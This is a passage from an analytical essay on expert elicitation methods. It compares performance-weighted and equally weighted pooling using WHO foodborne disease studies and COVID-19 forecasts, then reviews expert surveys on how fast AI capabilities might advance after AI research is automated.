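Even with more than twice as many experts, only 213 of the 632 panels had the minimum of four members who knew the subregion. For most of the rest, the analysts borrowed answers from elsewhere in the same region, and for some they used answers from countries with similar incomes. An estimate for one subregion could therefore be based largely on experts' answers about another.

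Comparing the two rounds is a weak test of either one's accuracy, because the second panel saw the first panel's results for the diseases both covered, along with a summary of published studies on the sources of disease. Agreement between the rounds could therefore come from experts staying close to figures they had just read. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, report that the estimated share from food rose in 148 combinations of disease and subregion and fell in 120. They think real changes in sanitation, farming and diagnosis are likely causes, but the second round also had different experts and subregion boundaries.

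The second round had one check that did not depend on the seeds. WHO's specialist groups reviewed the results for biological plausibility and asked experts with outlying answers to explain them and, if necessary, revise them. The elicited figures for the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* were inconsistent with its life cycle, so WHO went back to estimates from the first round. The figures for a tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*, conflicted with empirical data, so WHO replaced them with results from a systematic review. The weighting had not prevented these errors on the target questions. The reviewers caught them because they knew enough biology to rule out some answers. Reviewers of a panel on transition speed could also rule out some answers, such as a takeoff that needs more computing power than exists, but they would have far less established knowledge to work with.

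The elicited shares have a large effect on WHO's published figures. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden of 42 foodborne* that 42 hazards caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021, and attribute 866 million of them to food, mainly on the basis of the elicitation. Governments use such figures to decide where to spend money on food safety. WHO decided that using documented expert judgment was better than leaving the shares blank, even though nobody could verify most of the experts' estimates.

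### Forecasting COVID-19

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, experts also had little data, but their forecasts could soon be checked against events. *An Expert Judgment Model to Predict Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States* (2022) describes 13 surveys that Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich ran between February and May 2020. About twenty specialists in modelling infectious disease took part in a typical survey. They gave probabilities for quantities such as future reported cases and deaths, and McAndrew and Reich combined these in a linear pool with equal weights.

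The pool was more consistently accurate than any individual expert, although it rarely gave the best forecast on a particular question. It was the safer choice because an analyst couldn't have known beforehand which expert would be closest. Its short-term forecasts varied in accuracy, but McAndrew and Reich judged the pool's level of uncertainty appropriate.

In March and April 2020, the experts expected between 150,000 and 250,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States by the end of the year, but considered a total near one million plausible. The reported total was about 350,000. An official who had planned only for the central forecasts would have been unprepared, even though the experts' full distribution included the possibility of a much worse year.

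Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter compared experts' forecasts with the public's in *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021). In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four quantities for the end of the year. Each person gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

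| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 140 | 2,086 |
| Median forecast of UK deaths (official count: 75,346) | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of 75% ranges that contained the truth | 44% | 12% |

On average, the experts' ranges contained fewer than two of the four answers, when they should have contained about three. Laypeople did much worse. Even those who scored high on a numeracy test gave ranges that contained only 16% of the answers, so skill with numbers doesn't explain the experts' advantage. On deaths, the typical expert's best estimate was only slightly closer than the typical layperson's, and both were too low by a factor of at least 2.5. Across the four questions, the experts' main advantage was that they had a better idea of how wrong they might be.

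The 44% figure rests on less evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the 560 expert forecasts covered only four outcomes, all from the same pandemic and so not independent. The survey shows that these experts were overconfident about COVID-19 in April 2020, but it can't show how often they would be overconfident about other epidemics.

### Stable shares and growing epidemics

The share of *Salmonella* cases that come from food changes slowly, and errors in estimating it don't compound. If the true share is 55% and a panel says 50%, its estimate of foodborne cases will be about 9% too low. In an epidemic, small errors in the rate of spread compound with each round of infection. Suppose 1,000 people have a virus and each infects 1.1 others on average. After ten rounds, there will be about 2,600 new cases per round. If each infects 0.9 others instead, there will be about 350.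 An expert who is unsure whether the rate is 0.9 or 1.1 should be unsure of the number of new cases by a factor of more than seven.

Takeoff models contain a similar threshold. Software progress speeds up when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and fades when it is below 1. Experts who differ slightly about *r* may therefore differ greatly about the length of the transition, and a range for *r* that looks reasonable can imply a very wide range for that length. An expert who gives a narrow range for the length may not have worked out what their uncertainty about *r* implies.

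People also respond to an epidemic, and sometimes to the forecasts themselves. Suppose a panel predicts 500,000 deaths, the government closes schools and workplaces, and 50,000 people die. The panel might have been badly wrong, or its warning might have prevented most of the deaths it predicted. Experts on foodborne disease don't have this problem when they estimate shares for a past year, because nothing anyone does in response can change the answer.

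One solution is to ask for forecasts under stated policies, as McAndrew and Reich did in some of their surveys. The analyst can then score the forecast for the policy the government adopts, but the other forecasts remain untestable. The same would apply to a panel that estimated transition speed with and without a government-imposed slowdown. If AI companies or governments slowed development because the panel had estimated a short transition, a long transition wouldn't show that the estimate had been wrong.

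McAndrew and Reich also asked experts to estimate total infections at a time when tests were missing many cases. The same experts were forecasting reported cases, which anyone could check soon afterwards. An analyst could use their record on reported cases to judge how far to trust their estimates of total infections, and these two quantities are much more closely related than vegetable imports are to the sources of hepatitis A. But the experts had no such record until after the virus had begun to spread. If the transition to superhuman AI took three months, a panel that met weekly could complete about as many surveys as McAndrew and Reich did, but much of the transition would be over before the panel had a useful record.

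## Whether weighting by performance improves forecasts

The classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, but people who commission an elicitation want good answers to other questions. Performance weighting is therefore worth the extra effort only if it beats equal weighting on questions that were not used to set the weights.

### Testing on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke compared the two kinds of pool in 33 professional elicitations from 2006 to early 2015, for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke judged each pool by its combined score, the product of its calibration and information scores.

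Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was on average 3.4 times as high. The exception was the Nebraska study, where all the weight went to one expert with a calibration score of only 0.03. These scores are weak evidence for the method, because they come from the same seed questions that set the weights.

A fairer test scores the pools on seeds that weren't used to calculate the weights. If a panel has answered ten seeds, the analyst sets two aside, calculates the weights from the other eight, and scores both pools on the two set aside. The analyst repeats this for all 45 possible pairs and averages the scores, a method called cross-validation. Colson and Cooke set aside about 20% of the seeds each time, because weights calculated from much less than the remaining 80% were erratic.

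Performance weighting did better on this test in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that many wins would be about one in a thousand. But the average advantage was a factor of 1.44, much smaller than before. The ratio of the two combined scores ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies.

### Narrower ranges and worse calibration

On the hidden questions, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information score of the equally weighted pools but only about three-quarters of the calibration score, so the gain came entirely from narrower distributions.

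As in the WHO study, equal weighting gives a range that covers the panel's disagreements, while performance weighting often narrows the range by dropping most of the experts and, with them, most of the disagreement. If the remaining experts are as good as their scores suggest, the narrower range will still contain the truth as often as it should. But some of them will have scored well partly by luck, and their ranges will miss more often on new questions.

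Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the studies. Its average calibration score on hidden questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. They say that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range, and conclude that performance weighting achieves this "without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

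That conclusion seems too generous. With two hidden seeds, the calibration score is 0.94 if both true values fall inside the 90% ranges, one above its median and the other below. It is 0.36 if both fall inside but on the same side of their medians, and 0.19 or less if either falls outside. If every test used two seeds and half of the true values fell below the medians, an average score of 0.54 would mean that the 90% ranges contained the true value about 88% of the time, and 0.43 would mean about 74%. The real tests varied in size, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the narrower ranges may miss the true value about twice as often.

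Whether narrower ranges are worth more misses depends on the user. A company planning its stock levels might accept more misses for ranges half as wide. A government preparing for superhuman AI might not, because a transition much shorter than the range allows could be the case it most needs to prepare for. Users can't decide this from the combined score, because it treats doubling the information as fully making up for halving the calibration.

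Cross-validation also tests the general method, not the particular weights a client receives. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to hide three of the questions, and eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 runs. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were hidden.

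de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, removed experts and seeds from the same 49 studies and found that the optimised pools had relatively stable calibration scores. These findings are compatible. Optimisation picks whoever does best on the seeds that remain, so the pool's score can stay high even when the expert behind it changes. But two experts with equally good scores might give very different answers to the target question.

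### Clemen's re-analysis

Clemen was the first to ask how the method performs on new questions. In a 2008 comment, he hid one seed at a time, predicted it with weights based on the others, and then scored all the predictions together. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least 9 about 21% of the time, so this result is no evidence of an advantage. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because a method with a 70% chance of winning each study would reach the 11 wins needed for statistical significance in only about a third of such tests.

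Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but objected that hiding one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke explain the objection with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so a pool weighted by their success gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is hidden, the first expert has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the second's weight, so the pool gives the hidden toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Hiding a head has the opposite effect, so the pool does badly whichever toss is hidden.

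The coin example depends on an exact tie between heads and tails. If the tosses are independent, the nine visible ones carry no information about the hidden one, so over many sequences, predicting the hidden toss is as hard as predicting a new one. The example therefore doesn't show that Clemen's test was unfair on average. The test may have had other problems, since removing a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

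Cooke preferred to split the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and score the pools on the other, and then swap the halves. Thirteen older studies had enough seeds for this. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 0.47%. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of 21 or more. Even the 0.47% figure depends on treating the two halves of a panel as independent.

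Larger tests have mostly favoured Cooke's performance weighting. Colson and Cooke describe an analysis of 62 studies that tried every possible split and found performance weighting ahead in 45. They removed overlapping studies, added 33 of their own, and counted 54 wins in 73. They also report less favourable work that hid one seed at a time and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but not in 40 others, although the software used didn't reproduce the standard scores. Cooke invented the method, and he and his collaborators have done much of the favourable work, but they have published the data, so critics can repeat the tests.

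### Whether experts differ enough to weight

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are too hard to construct and evaluating experts poses practical problems. If they are right, the work of writing seed questions and testing experts on them is largely wasted. Cooke (2015), in a reply under the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) maintained that only experiments could decide the matter.

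Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether differences between experts are just noise, caused by tiredness, distraction or the choice of questions. For each panel, they randomly shuffled the answers to each seed question among the experts, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everybody's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences were noise. They estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

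This is good evidence that some people judge their uncertainty better than others, at least across the questions in one elicitation. But even if the differences are real, equal weighting can do at least as well, because weights based on a few questions contain errors, and these can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good must believe that the differences are noise.

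Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. Equal weights give their average an error variance of 0.625, and the best possible weights, 60% and 40%, reduce it only to 0.6. If an analyst with little data overestimates the better forecaster's advantage and uses 85% and 15%, the variance rises to 0.76, worse than with equal weights. Economists have long observed that simple averages often beat estimated weights. Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts* that estimation error can explain this only if the possible gains from ideal weights are small.

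The gains might be larger in Cooke's panels, because the experts differ so much. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Even imprecise weights can improve a forecast if they exclude experts whose ranges almost never contain the true value. But if the experts are all fairly good, imprecise weights could easily make the forecast worse.

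Hanea, McBride and colleagues studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Most questions resolved within a year, so they could compare forecasts with known outcomes. From the third year on, they grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them. That group did better than the others each time, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the year they report in detail. Applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its forecasts slightly more, but this improvement wasn't significant either, and it was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. The results suggest that past accuracy carries over to similar questions, but they give little support for fine distinctions among good forecasters.

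### Better central estimates

Many users look only at the central estimate, which the classical model isn't designed to improve. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared three ways to obtain one: averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of an equally weighted pool, and taking the median of a performance-weighted pool. Over 570 predictions, averaging medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool.

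They describe these results as improvements of 65% and 46%, but a ratio of 1.65 means the error fell by 39%, and 1.46 means it fell by 32%. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*, and the correct answer was 200. A few high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

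### Averaging distributions or quantiles

An analyst can also average every quantile across the experts, not just the median. This method, called quantile averaging, is popular because it needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. The 90% range of a linear pool of the two distributions would cover most of the distance from 0 to 11.

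The width of the averaged range is always the average of the experts' widths, so disagreement about where the truth lies doesn't widen it. By contrast, the variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, which grows as their means move apart.

Colson and Cooke report how weighting experts by performance affected calibration in the 33 studies. The table shows how often a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that the stated probabilities were correct.

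| | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging, equal weights | 18 of 33 | 9 of 33 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Best single expert | 7 of 33 | 0 of 33 |

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found a similar pattern when eight groups of experts forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's calibration score was 0.10 with quantile averaging and 0.36 with an equally weighted linear pool, and its 90% ranges contained 77% and 85% of the true values, respectively. Performance weighting mostly matched the linear pool on calibration and gave narrower distributions, but it was tested on the same 13 questions used to set the weights. Hemming and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance.

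Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, argue that disagreement can make a linear pool wider without indicating how large its error will be. They propose a simple alternative that ignores disagreement, and report that it produced better forecasts in simulations and several applications.

Both sides can be right, depending on how well calibrated the experts are. If each expert's 90% range contains the truth 90% of the time, the width that the linear pool adds for disagreement makes the combined range too wide. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width makes up for it. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies are poorly calibrated, which helps explain why the linear pool does so well there. An analyst should therefore use quantile averaging only when there is evidence that the experts' ranges are wide enough.

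### Comparing the three fields

Analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so in nearly all of these tests they hold back some seed questions and treat them as targets. The held-back seeds usually resemble the other seeds more closely than the real targets do, so weights can work well on the held-back seeds but poorly on the targets. The severity of this problem differs among nuclear safety, volcanology and epidemiology.

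| | Nuclear safety | Volcanology | Epidemiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the truth is known | Up to thousands of years for rare shaking | Months on Montserrat, perhaps generations at Vesuvius | Weeks for COVID-19 cases, perhaps never for food's share of a disease |
| How closely seeds match targets | Fairly closely in the joint US-European reactor study, which could use measurements of similar quantities | Loosely on Montserrat, where seeds were about past events around the world | Loosely in the WHO studies, which used food and health statistics |
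| Treatment of outliers | The Department of Energy dropped Expert 5 after seeing the results; later guidance reduces the weight of unsupported views | Seed scores set the weights, but a low calibration power kept the gaps small | Seed scores set the weights; in the second WHO round, reviewers also asked outliers to explain their answers |

The Montserrat panels got the quickest feedback over many years, and the reactor study had some of the seed questions that best matched its targets. No field had both advantages and a published comparison of weighting methods on real targets. Colson and Cooke left Montserrat out of their tests because the same people served on many of its panels.

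In other hazard panels, performance weighting did not do consistently better on hidden seeds in one field than in another. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the subjects of the studies that Colson and Cooke tested. The combined score of performance weighting was 2.6 times that of equal weighting for volcanic hazards on the island of Tristan da Cunha, 0.84 times for those at Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, and 1.5 times for earthquakes in Canterbury, New Zealand. In studies of infection, the ratio was 3.0 for a virus in donated blood and tissue and 0.68 for the transmission of a brain disease from deer to humans.

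Performance weighting sometimes failed even with good seed questions. In Cooke's split-half tests of the joint reactor study, it did better in both comparisons on how radioactive material disperses in the air, but worse in both on how rain deposits it. In one of the rain comparisons, the weighting selected very narrow distributions that were wrong, so the information score tripled while the calibration score fell from 0.11 to 0.0001.

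The best expert's calibration predicted the benefit of performance weighting better than the panel's field did. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting had an average advantage of 1.54 on hidden questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, compared with 1.14 otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference. A panel on transition speed would therefore benefit most from performance weighting if at least one or two of its members judged uncertainty well, which the organisers could not be sure of until they had scored the seed questions.

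Scores may also be a poor reason to give an outlier no weight when the target questions are far from the seeds. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about seed questions but rejects their argument that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Hanea and colleagues agree that analysts should keep the individual judgments alongside any pooled result. For transition speed, the organisers could publish the equal-weighted and performance-weighted pools along with every expert's distribution, and commit beforehand to using equal weights for the main result if performance weights fail on hidden seeds. Colson and Cooke similarly suggest using cross-validation to choose between the two methods. This would guard against weights that fail even on familiar questions, but it couldn't show that successful weights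 would also work for a transition nobody has observed.

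## What experts have been asked about the speed of the transition

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed experts about how fast AI will improve once it can do human work, including AI research. The answers differ widely, partly because each project chose its own start and end points. Most projects asked about something related to, but not the same as, the time between full automation of AI research and superintelligence.

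### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest survey. In October 2023 it emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those the emails reached. The paper came out in a journal in 2025, but the answers are three years old. AI Impacts asked most questions to only a random subset of the sample, so only about 300 people answered each question on transition speed.

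Two of these questions, whose wording appears in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Another group estimated the chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, over the same periods.

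| Event after HLMI | Answers | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |
| Dramatic rise in the rate of global technological improvement | 298 | 20% | 80% |

A third group, of 299 people, read a short argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave "about even chance" that this was broadly correct, but only just, since 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely and 29% called it likely or quite likely. A chart in the published paper pairs these labels with the wrong percentages, putting "quite likely" next to 0–20%.

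The median respondent clearly thought a two-year transition unlikely, but it is hard to tell from the two probabilities how long they expected it to take. A log-normal curve through 10% at two years and 60% at thirty has a median of about 19 years, but someone who thought the wait would probably be four years could have given the same two answers as someone who thought it would be 25. A government would most like to know whether it will have three years or fifteen, and both fall between the two dates in the survey.

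The end point is also loosely defined. AI Impacts counted machines as vastly better if they were vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. If the cost of running HLMI fell a hundredfold in two years and its abilities stayed the same, the end point would be reached without superintelligence.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI would be vastly better than humans as soon as HLMI arrives, because a machine that can do literally everything better than a person, and is built very differently, wouldn't be just a little better. On this reading, a 10% chance within two years makes no sense. Mowshowitz is probably right about most tasks, because machines would have passed humans at many of them long before HLMI. But HLMI arrives only when machines pass humans at the last and hardest task, and they might still be only slightly better at that one. Respondents could reasonably have read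 the question either way.

The medians have hardly changed since AI Impacts first asked these questions in 2016. The only one that differs is the thirty-year chance of vastly better AI, which was 50% then. Over the same period, the year by which respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047, and nearly all of that shift came after 2022. AI researchers have therefore revised their timelines much more than their views on speed. They may not have thought much about speed, since only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal even about when HLMI would arrive.

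### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts tested whether the format of the question affects when respondents expect HLMI. It randomly split them into two groups. One group estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights.

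The group asked to name years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of the milestone 17 years away, while the group asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups came from the same population and answered about the same milestone, so the question format alone doubled the estimate.

AI Impacts asked about the transition only with fixed numbers of years, two and thirty. Researchers predicted a longer wait for HLMI when asked in this format. If the same effect applies to the transition, the same researchers would have predicted a faster one if asked how many years after HLMI the chance would reach 50%, but AI Impacts didn't test this. Asking about two and thirty years may also have suggested to respondents that a transition of a few weeks wasn't worth considering.

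The name of a milestone can matter even more than the format of the question. AI Impacts asked another group about the "full automation of labor", when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so this should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. But the group's 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. They note that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the other group had first considered several specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. A question about transition speed names two milestones, and the wording of either could distort the answer.

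Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. A panel's estimates of the chance that the transition will take less than a month could vary in the same way.

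### A shorter wait on Metaculus

The most direct question is on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where a user called casens (2021) asked, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, how many months would pass between the first weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. For a related question about the wait for a "superintelligent oracle", the estimate was 22.4 months, with a range from about 5 to 159 months.

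Metaculus forecasters expected a much shorter transition than AI Impacts respondents did. They thought superintelligence was about as likely as not to arrive within three years of weak AGI, while the median AI Impacts respondent gave only a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years of HLMI. Weak AGI is presumably easier to reach than HLMI, so if the two groups had the same views, the Metaculus forecasters should have given the longer wait. Part of the difference may come from who took part, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. They also have little reason to fear a bad score on this question, which can stay open until 2150.

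### The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The participants were eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Five of the eight AI forecasters had a relevant higher degree or experience in machine learning research. METR says they don't represent AI experts in general.

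The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Comparing two very different models takes judgment, so the definition refers to a hypothetical panel of experts who assess the models' relative economic value.

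Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, a threefold acceleration. If effective compute grew fourfold a year over those six years, or about 4,100-fold in total, it would have to grow 64-fold a year for two years to meet the threshold.

The median AI forecaster gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to do so.

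Participants then assumed that AI had reached various research abilities by 2027. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the AI forecasters' to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing whether this happens would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But nearly all of the convergence came from the superforecasters. The AI forecasters may already have expected AI to reach that level, or thought it would make little difference to the rate of progress.

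Many participants already expected AI to beat humans by 2027 on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, so assuming it had done so changed their forecasts little. When the AI forecasters assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, they raised their estimates a lot and thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

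These numbers are hard to interpret as estimates of speed because the two years of rapid growth have to be over before 2029. If AI matched top researchers in the middle of 2027 and progress had been normal until then, effective compute would have to grow about 3.7 times faster than normal for the remaining 18 months. Someone who expected a threefold acceleration to begin then would have to answer no. A low probability could therefore mean that the participant expects slow progress or fast progress that starts too late.

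The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to society. Both gave probabilities for four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the AI forecasters' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. In their written reasons, the AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and thought physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects. So some of the disagreement was about what the milestone implied, similar to the ambiguity that Aspinall blames for many splits among experts.

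METR calls the results only suggestive, because the panel was small and its members disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. It recommends looking further into the disagreement over social effects before running a larger survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer a survey every month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

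LEAP's format is closer to structured expert judgment than the AI Impacts survey's is. On many questions, panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Because each person gives a range, analysts can separate the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts from disagreement between them. Across the first three surveys, each of these two sources accounted for about half of the total variation, so a chart of only the experts' medians would leave out about half of the uncertainty.

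The fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about the automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes this automation as the mechanism that some experts think will cause an explosion of capabilities. The published highlights cover indirect signs of automation, such as scores on a coding test, hiring of junior staff and the capacity of very large data centres. The best model soon overtook the median expert's forecast for the 2026 coding score. The median expert expected the data centres' capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030.

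Experts who gave similar forecasts of data centre capacity often had very different reasons. Some thought the building boom was a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without any increase in staff. These two groups would probably disagree strongly about transition speed, but an analyst couldn't use these forecasts to tell them apart.

LEAP's longest-range forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive rather than how fast the transition will be. In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, panellists considered an AI that beats the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance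 that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. A footnote in the same post defines such AI by top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

Panellists also rated how important they expected AI to be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale for technologies, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, though about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

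### What a 23% answer meant

The first LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario was closest to what some heads of AI companies had predicted. According to the original report, the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure as the odds experts gave the technology leaders' timeline.

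LEAP panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Two experts can therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about the chance of rapid progress. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 95% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. That expert's answer is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%. Another expert is certain that progress won't be rapid, but also answers 23% because they expect some panellists to interpret the descriptions differently and choose the rapid scenario anyway.

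After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't show how panellists understood the question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and some people probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress.

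The institute asked the question this way so that it could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The question about AGI before 2100 also depends on what panellists will agree, but its answers are easier to interpret because it asks for a probability. An elicitation on transition speed would have a similar problem, because experts may not agree on when superintelligence has arrived. It could first ask each expert for their own probability, and then separately for a forecast of the panel's later verdict.

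### Laboratory and academic researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, mostly AI researchers, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past and nine were in academia. The rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

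Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own, but disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical about explosive growth.

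Participants named computing power as a possible limit on progress in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out experiments and coming up with good ideas, often expecting ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. That ability is close to the "research taste" central to the AI Futures Project's revised model.

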